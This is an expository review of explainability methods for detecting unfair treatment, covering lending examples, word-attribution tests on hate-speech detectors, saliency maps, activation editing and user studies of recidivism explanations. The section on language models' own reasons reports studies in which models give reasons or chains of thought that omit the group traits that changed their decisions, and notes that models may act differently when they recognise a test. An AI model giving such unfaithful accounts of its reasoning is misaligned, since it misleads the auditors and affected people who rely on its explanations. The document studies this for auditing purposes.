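The first argument for yes is that lenders should judge every group by the same criteria. Popoola and Sheppard argue that a lender breaks the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act if it judges men mainly on credit scores and women mainly on employment history, even if it approves both at the same rate. They say this prohibition corresponds precisely to Regime B. Their argument concerns disparate treatment, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's decision to stop using disparate impact does not affect it.

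Different reasoning for different groups also has practical consequences. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes two approved applicants who are identical except for their group. The model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. If both take on the same additional debt, the first may lose access to credit while the second keeps it. An outcome metric calculated on today's applicants would not reveal this difference.

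But a pair can get the same decision and a high score even when the lender applies one rule to everybody. For example, a member of group B has a high income and a steady job and lives in the north. The closest match in group A also has both, but most likely lives in the south. Model P approves both applicants, yet their score is 0.42 because the district influences each decision differently, even though P uses the same formula. The measure is therefore useful for detecting proxies, which the flip test misses. However, a high score does not prove that a lender judged the groups by different standards, so the claim that the measure matches the law precisely is too strong.

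Judging groups by different standards is not always unfair. Deck and colleagues give the example of admission tests. Students whose families can pay for coaching and repeated attempts may get higher scores than equally able students whose families can't. If the same score predicts different college results for the two groups, a model that treats the score the same way for both will underestimate some of the poorer students. Hate speech detection is another example, because people use different words to abuse different groups. A detector that must weigh words identically for every target may work best for the group that appears most often in the training data.

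The lender should therefore have to justify a difference in reasoning rather than eliminate it automatically. If changing only the group in an applicant's record changes the weight the model gives to income, the lender should show that income predicts repayment differently in the two groups and that using this difference does not leave the worse-off group even worse off. If the formula is the same for everyone and only the inputs differ, the lender should have to defend the features it uses, such as the north district.

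Some critics think this discussion defines procedural fairness too narrowly. *The Fairness Field Guide* cites Xiang and Raji, who argue that procedural fairness in law covers the system around the algorithm and how people use it. Deck and colleagues cite six requirements from research on organisations: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias, and a way to correct mistakes. Comparing influence scores addresses consistency and may help with bias, but a refused applicant would not learn from it how to appeal or whether anyone at the lender has the authority to reverse the decision.

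## Explanations of text, image and language models

The methods described so far work on tables, where one column may hold the protected attribute. Comments, photographs and letters have no such column, so a person's group shows only through signs such as a name, a pronoun, an identity term ("Muslim", "Black") or skin tone. An explanation can reveal direct discrimination only by showing that the model relied on one of these signs, so someone has to decide which signs to look for.

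Suppose the invented lender asks applicants to write a letter instead of filling in a form. Our refused applicant's letter includes a name common in group B and mentions a high income, no steady job and a home in the north. A model that follows D's rule deducts a point for the name, and one that follows P's rule deducts a point for the word "north". An auditor who checks only a list of group B names will catch D but miss P. Real text contains less obvious proxies. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that hate speech detectors are biased against African-American English, a dialect that a list of identity terms would not cover.

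### Scoring the influence of words

A neural network that reads text first splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A token influence score measures how much one token contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP can produce such scores, but there are other common ways to do it:

- *Occlusion* removes a token, runs the model again and records how much the output changes.
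- *Gradient methods* calculate the slope of the output for every number in the embedding, meaning how fast the output would change if that number rose slightly. Input × gradient multiplies each slope by the number itself. Integrated Gradients first averages the slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- *Attention methods* use the weights with which the network combines information from different tokens.

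Occlusion is the easiest method to check by hand. Under D's rule, removing the name from our applicant's letter raises the score from 1 to 2, so the name has an influence of −1.

A gradient method produces hundreds of numbers per token, and the software has to reduce them to one. Taking the mean keeps the sign, but positive and negative numbers can cancel. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, avoids this but loses the sign. If a token's numbers were +3 and −3, the mean would be 0 and the L2 norm about 4.2. An auditor using the L2 norm can see that an applicant's name mattered but not whether it helped or harmed the applicant.

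### Testing word scores on hate speech detectors

Wang and colleagues tested whether token scores can expose unfairness in software that detects hate speech. The comments came from two public data sets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and mentioned race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a good reason to call a comment toxic. They trained two older text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, but only instructed three small language models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) to do the task. They compared 16 variants of token scores.

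They measured group fairness by the gaps between groups in accuracy, in false positives (harmless comments flagged as toxic) and in false negatives (toxic comments missed). They also measured *individual unfairness*, a version of the flip test that uses probabilities instead of decisions:

$$\text{IU}(x) = \left| f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted, $G$ is the set of groups, $g$ is the group that the comment mentions, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same comment with the words for $g$ replaced by words for another group $g'$. The two kinds of measure can give different impressions of the same model. Swapping the racial terms changed BERT's probability by only 3.2 percentage points on average, but its false negative rates for comments mentioning Black and white people differed by 10.0 points.

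The first experiment asked whether token scores can find biased predictions. For each comment, Wang and colleagues took the largest score among the identity words, ignoring the sign when comparing sizes, and calculated its correlation with individual unfairness. The table shows some results for race in Civil Comments, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3 4B |
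|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, without signs | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that occlusion and the L2 methods detect biased predictions effectively. This seems right for BERT, although occlusion has a built-in advantage because it works much like the fairness measure. Occlusion reruns the model with the identity word removed, and the fairness measure reruns it with the word replaced. For Qwen3 4B, even the best correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

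Among Qwen3 4B's 4,000 predictions on comments about race, the half with the highest gradient scores had an average individual unfairness of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the rest. Some of this difference may reflect the model's confidence. When a model is almost certain of its answer, changing any single word barely moves the probability, so both the gradient and the unfairness tend to be small. Comparing the identity words' scores with those of other words in the same comment would help show how much of the difference comes from confidence.

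An explanation method's overall fidelity did not predict how well it detected bias. DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the network's layers, did best on BERT at identifying the words that mattered most to the prediction, but its correlation with individual unfairness was 0.40, well below occlusion's. An auditor who chooses a method for its overall fidelity may therefore choose a poor detector of bias.

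In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores can pick the fairest of several models. For each classifier, they compared the ordinary version with six versions corrected for bias, and for each language model, they compared four prompts. They ranked these candidates by their average reliance on identity words in a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then compared this ranking with individual unfairness on separate test comments. None of the explanation methods consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation comments, which ranked the language model candidates perfectly. Neither the explanations nor the direct measurement predicted gaps in error rates between groups better than chance.

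In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues used the scores during training. They added a penalty for relying on identity words:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures the model's errors, $L_{\text{debias}}$ measures the average influence of the identity words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty consistently reduced the gap in false negatives, usually with little loss of accuracy. With Integrated Gradients as the explanation method, BERT's gap in false negatives between comments mentioning Black people and those mentioning white people fell from 8.9 points to 2.1, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the gap in accuracy between the groups grew from 1.6 points to 3.3, even in the version selected to balance accuracy against that gap.

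Combining the penalty with more balanced training data reduced individual unfairness almost to zero in some cases. However, Wang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of these models, and a model that labelled every comment harmless with the same confidence would also score zero on individual unfairness.

### Why the scores fail at choosing a model

Influence scores have no common scale across models. If the lender multiplied all of model D's weights and its cut-off by ten, every decision would stay the same, but the coefficient on group B would go from −1 to −10. Within a single model, the scores can still help sort comments by how much an identity word mattered. Wang and colleagues give a related reason for the failure, which is that correcting a model for bias changes how it behaves and therefore its scores.

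An explanation can meet a lower standard when it is used in training, because the penalty only has to push the model in a useful direction, and the developer can then measure fairness and discard versions that got worse. Wang and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and kept the version with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. They think this is why their results were better than those of an earlier study, which chose the strength by accuracy alone.

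Using an explanation method in training can also make that method worse at detecting bias. After Wang and colleagues penalised attention to identity words, attention scores became much worse at finding the bias that remained, while occlusion and most of the L2 methods still worked. An auditor should therefore ask which explanation method the developer used in training and check the model with a different one.

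The scores that did best in automatic tests were not always the most useful to people. In a small test with 48 comments, annotators used explanations to rate how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness when they saw unsigned occlusion scores, but only 0.12 when they saw the L2 version of input × gradient, which they had rated the easiest to understand.

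### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map that colours each part of an image by its influence on the output. Gradient methods calculate how sharply the output changes as each pixel changes. Other methods hide parts of the image. *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2024) adapts one such method, random masking, to software that decides whether two photographs show the same person.

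Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards:

1. The software runs the network on the image and records the activity of every unit.
2. It treats the output score as a total amount of "relevance" to share out.
3. It divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed.
4. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

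In the simplest version, unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_j a_j w_{jk}}\, R_k$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activity, $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$. If two units contribute 2 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, as *Towards Fairness for the Right Reasons* (2025) explains, so the pixels' relevance adds up to the output score, much as SHAP values add up to a difference in outputs.

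Saliency maps work best when the suspicious feature occupies a particular place. Google's PAIR research group trained a classifier on pictures of cats and dogs in which every cat picture had a watermark. The maps generally highlighted the watermark's position, though less precisely in pictures without one. In such cases, an auditor can draw a box around the feature and compare the relevance the map assigns inside and outside the box.

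A model's use of skin tone is harder to identify from a map because skin tone covers the same pixels as the nose, cheeks and forehead. A map that highlights a cheek looks the same whether the model responded to the cheek's shape or its colour. A map also explains only one result. *FaceX* (2024) points out that individual maps can reveal a biased decision but cannot support general statements about the model.

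### Forty people compare fair and biased face-recognition models

Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, tested whether people can recognise a biased model from its saliency maps. They trained a fair face-recognition model on a balanced set of synthetic faces, and made two biased models by restricting the training data. The data for one model included light-skinned faces only from the front, and the data for the other included dark-skinned faces only from the front.

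In each of 32 trials, forty people compared relevance propagation maps from different models and chose one of the models. They chose the fair model over the model with restricted dark-skinned faces 52.8% of the time, not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.36). They chose the model with restricted light-skinned faces over the fair model 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). Their confidence did not reliably indicate which model was fair.

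The second result suggests that the maps misled people, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies, because a binomial test treats every choice as independent and each participant made many choices. It is less surprising that participants failed to identify the fair model, because the bias came from what the training data left out (representation bias). A map can show which parts of a face influenced one result, but not how often the model fails on dark-skinned faces seen from the side. An auditor would learn more by comparing error rates for light-skinned and dark-skinned faces in each pose.

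### When a language model writes its own reasons

Language models can explain a decision in ordinary sentences, which readers may find easier to follow than scores or heat maps. Many models also write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. But this text may not describe what produced the decision. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could justify stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

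Researchers usually test for this by extending the flip test to text:

1. They make two versions of a question or application that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name or pronoun.
2. They ask the model for a decision and its reasons in each case.
3. They measure how often the decision changes and which group it favours.
4. They check whether the reasons mention the group, especially where the decision changed.

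The comparison is necessary because each explanation may look reasonable by itself. Suppose the lender used a language model that followed D's rule. It might explain our applicant's refusal by their lack of a steady job, and the approval of someone in group A with the same finances by their high income. Both facts would be true of both applicants, so neither explains why the decisions differ.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models for racial and gender bias in hiring. They gave the models real résumés from the information technology sector with names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. In a simple version of the task, with instructions not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction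 to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

Karvonen and Marks looked for mentions of race or gender in the reasons that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave for their decisions. They used a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had special training in reasoning, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but they found no acknowledgment of either in its reasoning.

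### How often newer tests find hidden reasons

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender, whereas *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for characteristics to test. One language model reads some of the applications and proposes characteristics that might affect decisions. For each characteristic, the software then creates pairs of applications that differ in it and gives both versions to the model under study. The software reports a hidden bias if the characteristic has a statistically significant effect on decisions and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

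They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table shows how many had hidden effects and how large those effects were, in percentage points:

| Decision | Gender: models affected | Gender: size | Race or ethnicity: models affected | Race or ethnicity: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Loan | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
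| University admission | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

All these effects favoured women or minorities. In one pair of loan applications, changing a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Claude described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one case and an acceptable risk in the other. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasons in 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed.

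The study selects effects that rarely appear in the models' reasons, so its results do not show that such influences are always hidden, or how often the reasons reveal bias in general. Its tables also list 40 combinations of model and characteristic in which the characteristic appeared in the reasons too often for the bias to count as hidden.

Of the seven models, Grok gave the most open responses. For one characteristic related to race, 67.5% of its ordinary responses commented on race, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, its responses sometimes cited diversity as an advantage. In loan decisions, they mentioned applicants' demographic details but described them as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as disclosure. That seems too generous, because if changing the detail changes the decision, the dismissal is false and may reassure a reader who would otherwise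 have been suspicious.

Asking a model whether it was biased may not help either. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B whether stereotypes had influenced its hate speech judgements. It answered yes for only 86 of 4,000, and those 86 had lower individual unfairness than the others (0.065 points compared with 2.59). GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, did better at assessing the same judgements. The 399 it flagged had an average unfairness of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest.

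In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026), seven models, most of them small, chose among five invented doctors whose names, ratings, fees and other details varied at random. A female name raised a doctor's chance of being recommended by 2.5 percentage points. Compared with white-sounding names, Black-sounding names raised it by 1.3 points, Hispanic names by 2.8 and South Asian names by 2.9. Yet when Gillani and Baig analysed 21,143 reasons the models gave for their choices, gender and ethnicity each appeared in at most 0.03% of them.

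Ratings and fees mattered far more than gender, so truthful reasons would mention gender only some of the time. The size of the gender effect gives a rough minimum for how often. On average, half of the five doctors have female names, and each gains 2.5 percentage points in the chance of being recommended, which adds up to about 6 points per choice. So in at least 6% of choices, the recommended doctor would have lost the recommendation with a male name. That is about 200 times the rate at which the reasons mentioned gender. Different names from the same group also had different effects, so part of the apparent gender effect may come from particular names.

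Gillani and Baig also gave 50 of the choices to four Claude models, including Claude Fable 5. All four chose doctors with female names more often (22% to 24% of the time) than doctors with male names (16% to 19%). This pilot was too small for firm conclusions, and it reports only the models' choices. None of these studies examines the reasons that Claude Fable 5 or later models give, so the finding that reasons omit the group comes from older or smaller models.

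The size of the measured bias also depends on how researchers test for it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026) found that models' ratings of Black and white job candidates differed by only 0.04 standard deviations on average. It also measured how often models recognised the task as a fairness test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would when screening real applicants, and its reasons may differ too.

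### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for influences that its reasons omit. As a language model reads a text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks ran open models on invented scenarios and averaged the activations separately for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction that represented race or gender. They then removed the difference along that direction while the model read real résumés:

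$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the original activation, $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups along it. The formula moves every candidate's activation to the midpoint along $u$ and leaves the rest of it unchanged. When Karvonen and Marks edited activations this way for both race and gender, differences in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5.

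When résumés had no names but mentioned a college, models favoured candidates affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. Editing the same direction, which was learned from other texts, also reduced this difference. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race and used it.

This is stronger evidence than finding that a model represents race, since a model can represent information without using it. But Karvonen and Marks edited open models such as Gemma and Mistral, while the reasons they searched came from commercial models, so they did not compare what a model wrote with what happened inside that same model. Outsiders usually can't make that comparison for commercial systems because they lack access to the activations.

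Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for an internal representation of a person's expertise. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for sentences by novices from the average for sentences by experts. Adding this direction to a small Gemma model's activations raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%.

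The abstract states that gender, race and socioeconomic status influence this representation even when a model's visible behaviour shows no difference. The evidence for race and gender is weaker than the abstract suggests, because the caption to the main chart reports no significant differences for either. Socioeconomic status had clearer effects, but these also showed in how difficult the language of the models' answers was, so an auditor could have found them without examining the models' internals.

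A model's internal activity can also help trace where a bias comes from. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared models before and after alignment, the training that adapts a model to human preferences. Across 20 aligned models, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely than white ones, while disabled candidates were 6% less likely than non-disabled ones. In the final layer of the open model Olmo 3 32B, alignment had shifted the representations of women and Black candidates towards hiring and that of disabled candidates away from it. Disability also appeared less often than race or gender in the safety part of Olmo's alignment data. This imbalance may have caused the different treatment, but confirming that would require retraining the model on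 more balanced data.

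## Four explanation types tested on readers of a recidivism model

Language models often leave race and gender out of the reasons they give. But even an explanation that names the group has no effect unless readers react to it. Two early experiments measured readers' reactions by asking them how fair a decision was. A low rating shows that something bothered the reader, but not necessarily that the reader recognised unfair treatment.

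### Invented decisions with no correct answer

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) compared influence, demographic, case-based and "sensitivity" explanations in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. A sensitivity explanation is a kind of counterfactual explanation that shows how much each feature would have to change, by itself, to change the decision.

The researchers made up the decisions and the explanations. In one scenario, an insurer denies its cheapest rate to a driver named Sarah. The case-based explanation describes Claire, an earlier customer with a similar age and driving record, who had an accident the following year. Other scenarios involved loans, promotions and frozen bank accounts, and every decision went against the person. Participants used a five-point scale to say whether the process was fair, whether the factors were appropriate and whether the person deserved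 the outcome.

In the larger online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 cases, with either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation. The style mostly made no difference, except to ratings of whether the process was fair in the loan cases (p = 0.046) and whether the factors were appropriate (p = 0.001). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the style had no real effect. Another 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or insurers, each using a different style. The differences were clearer in this group, and participants rated case-based explanations lower, most consistently when compared with sensitivity explanations.

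The result is inconclusive partly because it depended on whether people could compare explanation styles. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style get used to it and pay more attention to the details of each case. They also acknowledge that the explanations differed in length and format, which could have affected the ratings. Dodge and colleagues add that the explanations did not all describe the same cases.

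More fundamentally, no model had made these decisions. Nobody can say whether Sarah's insurer discriminated against women, so a low rating could not be correct or mistaken. In interviews with 19 other people, some objections were not about groups. One participant complained that the software was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage", an objection that would apply equally to a model that treated every group the same.

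### A model with a known racial bias

Dodge and colleagues tried to fix these problems by generating all four styles automatically from a real model. The model was a logistic regression that used race, age, the seriousness of the charge, earlier convictions and juvenile convictions to predict whether Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend. They trained one version on the raw data and another on data that software had altered to reduce racial bias while keeping the changes to each record small.

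The coefficient on race fell from 0.177 in the raw version to −0.036 in the processed one. Being African American therefore raised the predicted odds of reoffending by about 19% in the raw version and lowered them by about 4% in the processed version. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 67.1% and 67.6%.

Even in the raw version, race rarely decided the prediction. Changing a defendant's race moves the log-odds by 0.177, which can reverse a prediction only if the model's confidence in it is no higher than

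$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.177}} \approx 54\%$$

Dodge and colleagues found that 23 of the 1,056 test cases failed the flip test. The model's confidence in these cases averaged 52% and never exceeded 54%, as the formula predicts.

Each participant saw one of the four styles. The influence explanation showed each coefficient as a row of plus or minus signs. The sensitivity explanation listed the changes to single features that would have reversed the prediction. The demographic and case-based explanations gave the percentages and matching records described earlier.

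In one sensitivity explanation, participants read about a defendant called Nolan: "If Nolan had been 'Caucasian', he would have been predicted to be NOT likely ..."

Dodge and colleagues expected the two local styles, sensitivity and case-based, to be better at distinguishing flip-test failures from other cases. The comparison below uses the invented lender's model D to illustrate why. Our refused applicant from group B has a high income but no steady job, and a second refused member of group B has neither. Both live in the north, and the past records include who repaid.

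| Style | Our applicant | Applicant with neither asset |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Income +2, job +2, group B −1 | The same |
| Demographic | 25% of group B defaulted, and so on | The same |
| Sensitivity | Belonging to group A, or having a steady job, would have led to approval | No single change would have led to approval |
| Case-based | 0% of identical past applicants defaulted | 100% of identical past applicants defaulted |

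Only our applicant fails the flip test. The two global explanations are identical for both people, so a reader would have to work out from the model's weights which of them was refused because of the group. The sensitivity explanation names the group directly. The case-based explanation also distinguishes the two people, but shows only that refusing our applicant was a mistake.

### How the ratings differed between styles

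In September 2018, Dodge and colleagues recruited 160 US workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They assigned 20 people to each combination of explanation style and model version. Each participant judged six defendants, two from the flip-test failures and four from other cases. Many of the 23 failures had identical features, so only eight distinct ones were available.

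For each defendant, participants first made their own prediction, then saw the model's prediction with an explanation and rated their agreement with the statement "How the software made the prediction was fair" from 1 to 7. The table shows the main results. Dodge and colleagues call a result significant if p is below 0.05 and marginally significant if it is between 0.05 and 0.10.

| Result | p |
|---|---|
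| Participants rated flip-test failures less fair than other cases | < 0.001 |
| Participants rated the raw version less fair than the processed one | 0.03 |
| Sensitivity explanations separated failures from other cases better than influence explanations | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity explanations separated them better than demographic explanations | 0.07 |
| Case-based explanations separated them better than influence explanations | 0.07 |
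| The styles differed in how well they exposed failures in the raw version in particular | 0.66 |
| The same test after adding participants' views on race and machine learning | 0.03 |

These results weakly support the claim that local explanations are better at distinguishing individual cases. Comparing each of the two local styles with each of the two global styles gives four comparisons. One was significant, two were marginal, and for the fourth, between case-based and demographic explanations, Dodge and colleagues report no difference. None met the threshold of p < 0.0125 that a strict correction for four comparisons would require.

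The flip-test failures also differed from the other cases in that all of them were close calls, so a participant had good reason to doubt the prediction without thinking about race. A better comparison would use close calls that pass the flip test. For example, the raw version might only just predict that a Black defendant will not reoffend. Changing the defendant's race to white would lower the predicted risk further, so the prediction would stay the same. If participants rated such cases as low as the failures, they would be reacting to uncertainty rather than discrimination.

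This problem affects case-based explanations most. In a close call, the share of identical defendants who reoffended is often near 50%, whether or not race affected the prediction. Sensitivity explanations provide better evidence because they show readers directly when changing race would change the prediction. One participant who read such an explanation called the prediction "racial profiling".

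Giving every case the same rating is not necessarily a mistake either. The raw version adds to the predicted risk of every Black defendant, even when the prediction would be the same without the addition. Someone who saw this in an influence explanation could reasonably call the process unfair in all six cases. That person would have understood the model correctly, but the experiment would count the identical ratings as a failure to separate the cases.

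Dodge and colleagues recommend global explanations for evaluating a whole model and local ones for examining individual decisions. This is sensible, given what each kind contains, but they report no test showing that readers of global explanations were better at recognising the bias of the raw version.

### Readers' views on using race

Dodge and colleagues expected sensitivity explanations to stand out most when people judged flip-test failures in the raw version. The averages followed this pattern, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). They then added participants' views to the analysis.

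After the six cases, participants rated the use of race in predicting crime on five scales, such as "unethical" to "ethical". About a third (33.1%) were neutral or considered it fair. The expected pattern became significant (p = 0.03) when the analysis included participants' views on race and on machine learning. Their views on race also affected the pattern (p = 0.05). People who thought it unfair to use race gave much lower ratings when they read in a sensitivity explanation that race had changed the prediction. The other participants did not give much lower ratings in those cases, and they rated the raw version no less fair than the processed one.

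The finding is plausible and suggests that people were reacting to race rather than just to close calls, but it is exploratory. Dodge and colleagues started with a complicated statistical model and removed terms that were not significant. A third of the participants is about 53 people, or six or seven for each combination of style and version. Participants also gave their views after reading the explanations, and someone who had just read that race changed a defendant's prediction might object more strongly to its use. Asking for these views a week earlier would avoid this problem.

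Participants who approved of using machine learning to support decisions gave higher fairness ratings overall (p < 0.001), and global explanations raised their ratings further. The difference between influence and case-based explanations also depended significantly on this attitude (p = 0.01). An influence explanation may therefore reassure people who already trust the software, even when the model is biased. Participants' *need for cognition*, or how much they enjoy thinking hard, made no detectable difference.

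### What a fairness rating measures

To find out whether an explanation helps people detect unfairness, we have to compare their ratings of unfair and fair decisions:

$$\text{separation} = \text{mean rating of fair cases} - \text{mean rating of unfair cases}$$

An explanation that lowers every rating by one point makes the software look worse, but it leaves the gap between the ratings of fair and unfair decisions unchanged, so it doesn't help anyone identify the unfair ones. The same reasoning applies to the comparison between the raw and processed versions, which involves whole models rather than individual cases.

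Separation is still an imperfect measure of detection, because it combines noticing with objecting. A participant who understands that race changed Nolan's prediction but sees nothing wrong with that may give it a high rating, and so may one who didn't notice the effect of race. Dodge and colleagues could have also asked whether the prediction would have been different if the person had been of another race. The flip test gives the correct answer to that question, which doesn't depend on the participant's opinion about using race.

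The written comments show that many other things affected the ratings. Some participants trusted any system that relied on a large data set, while others wanted a human to decide. Several complained that the model left out relevant facts, such as how recently a defendant had committed earlier offences. One person who saw sensitivity explanations from the raw version thought a prediction was "so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair". The explanation may have been accurate for that defendant, but it gave this participant a favourable view of a biased model.

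After reading an influence explanation of the processed version, another participant called that version fair because it relied on age and earlier convictions rather than race. That is a reasonable judgement about direct discrimination. But uneven policing can make a criminal record a proxy for race. The flip test does not detect proxies, so the experiment did not test whether readers recognised indirect discrimination in individual cases.

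A good justification can also raise fairness ratings without making the decision fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which people were more likely to consider a human's or a machine's decision fair if they received clear, individual reasons for it. Daish, Dix and colleagues note in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) that evaluations of fairness explanations typically measure such perceptions rather than the decisions people make with the software.

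### Are case-based explanations inherently limited?

Dodge and colleagues conclude that people generally see case-based explanations as less fair, but the statistical evidence is weak. After adjusting for participants' views, case-based explanations received lower ratings than influence explanations (p = 0.06) and demographic explanations (p = 0.08). Before the adjustment, explanation style had no clear overall effect on ratings. Binns and colleagues found a similar disadvantage when people could compare styles, which makes the result more credible.

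The comments suggest that many readers thought the explanations were poor justifications. One objected that the software had compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom just over half had reoffended. Others doubted that any two people are identical, or said they had learned little about how the software reached its prediction. None of these complaints shows that the reader had discovered racial discrimination.

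Dodge and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on opinions. In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical past defendants had the outcome that the model predicted, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. In 24%, the share was between 45% and 55%, which hardly justifies a confident prediction. Dodge and colleagues call this an inherent "unsoundness". The two percentages can't be added, because cases with a share between 45% and 50% count in both.

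The numbers show that these explanations often fail to justify a prediction, but an explanation that exposes a weak prediction is useful. The model gives all defendants with identical features the same prediction. If 52% of them reoffended, no model limited to those features can be right about more than 52% of them, and a judge ought to know that. An influence explanation would hide this uncertainty because it only marks features with plus and minus signs.

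A contradiction is even more informative if there are enough identical defendants to rule out chance. Logistic regression adds up a separate effect for each characteristic, so it can get a particular combination wrong even when most of the matching records had the opposite outcome. If such errors mostly raised the predicted risk of one racial group, they would be a reason to investigate the model. The records contradicted the model 16% of the time, but Dodge and colleagues do not break down this figure by race, so it does not show whether the contradictions reveal unfair treatment.

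Some other limitations come from the design of the search. For example, it matched on race, so readers could not compare Nolan with otherwise identical people of another race. The quality of the examples also depends on the data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that examples drawn mainly from the majority group may be uninformative for members of a minority.

Explanations that show only past people's outcomes seem inherently limited, because they cannot show how the model used any feature. A later experiment suggests that adding the model's predictions for those people makes the explanations more useful.

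### When examples helped people overrule the model

In 2023, Chen, Liao (who also worked on the recidivism study) and colleagues compared examples with influence scores by measuring how often people made correct decisions (*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*). Thirteen of the 26 participants judged whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000, and the other 13 guessed people's professions from online biographies.

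Participants first decided 16 cases without help. They then decided the same cases again with the model's predictions, half of them with LIME explanations and half with examples. Each example-based explanation showed the two most similar people in the training data, along with the model's prediction and the correct answer for each. The model was right in 10 of the 16 cases, or 62.5%.

| Correct decisions | Without AI | With LIME | With examples |
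|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With examples, people did better than either they or the model did alone. The improvement over working without AI was marginally significant for income (p = 0.07) and significant for professions (p = 0.04). LIME did not significantly improve results overall, because it made people more likely to accept the model's predictions, right or wrong.

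The labels on the examples seem to have been especially helpful. Participants made the right final decision in 20 of 23 cases when the model was wrong about both the person and the two examples, but in only 9 of 33 when it was wrong about the person and right about both examples. Examples can therefore help people notice a model's errors, but they can also make a wrong prediction look trustworthy if the model's predictions for the examples are correct.

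The participants' preferences did not match their performance. Eleven preferred LIME, ten preferred examples and five had no preference, but seven of the eleven who preferred LIME made better decisions with examples. This makes the low ratings from readers in the recidivism study a weaker reason to dismiss case-based explanations.

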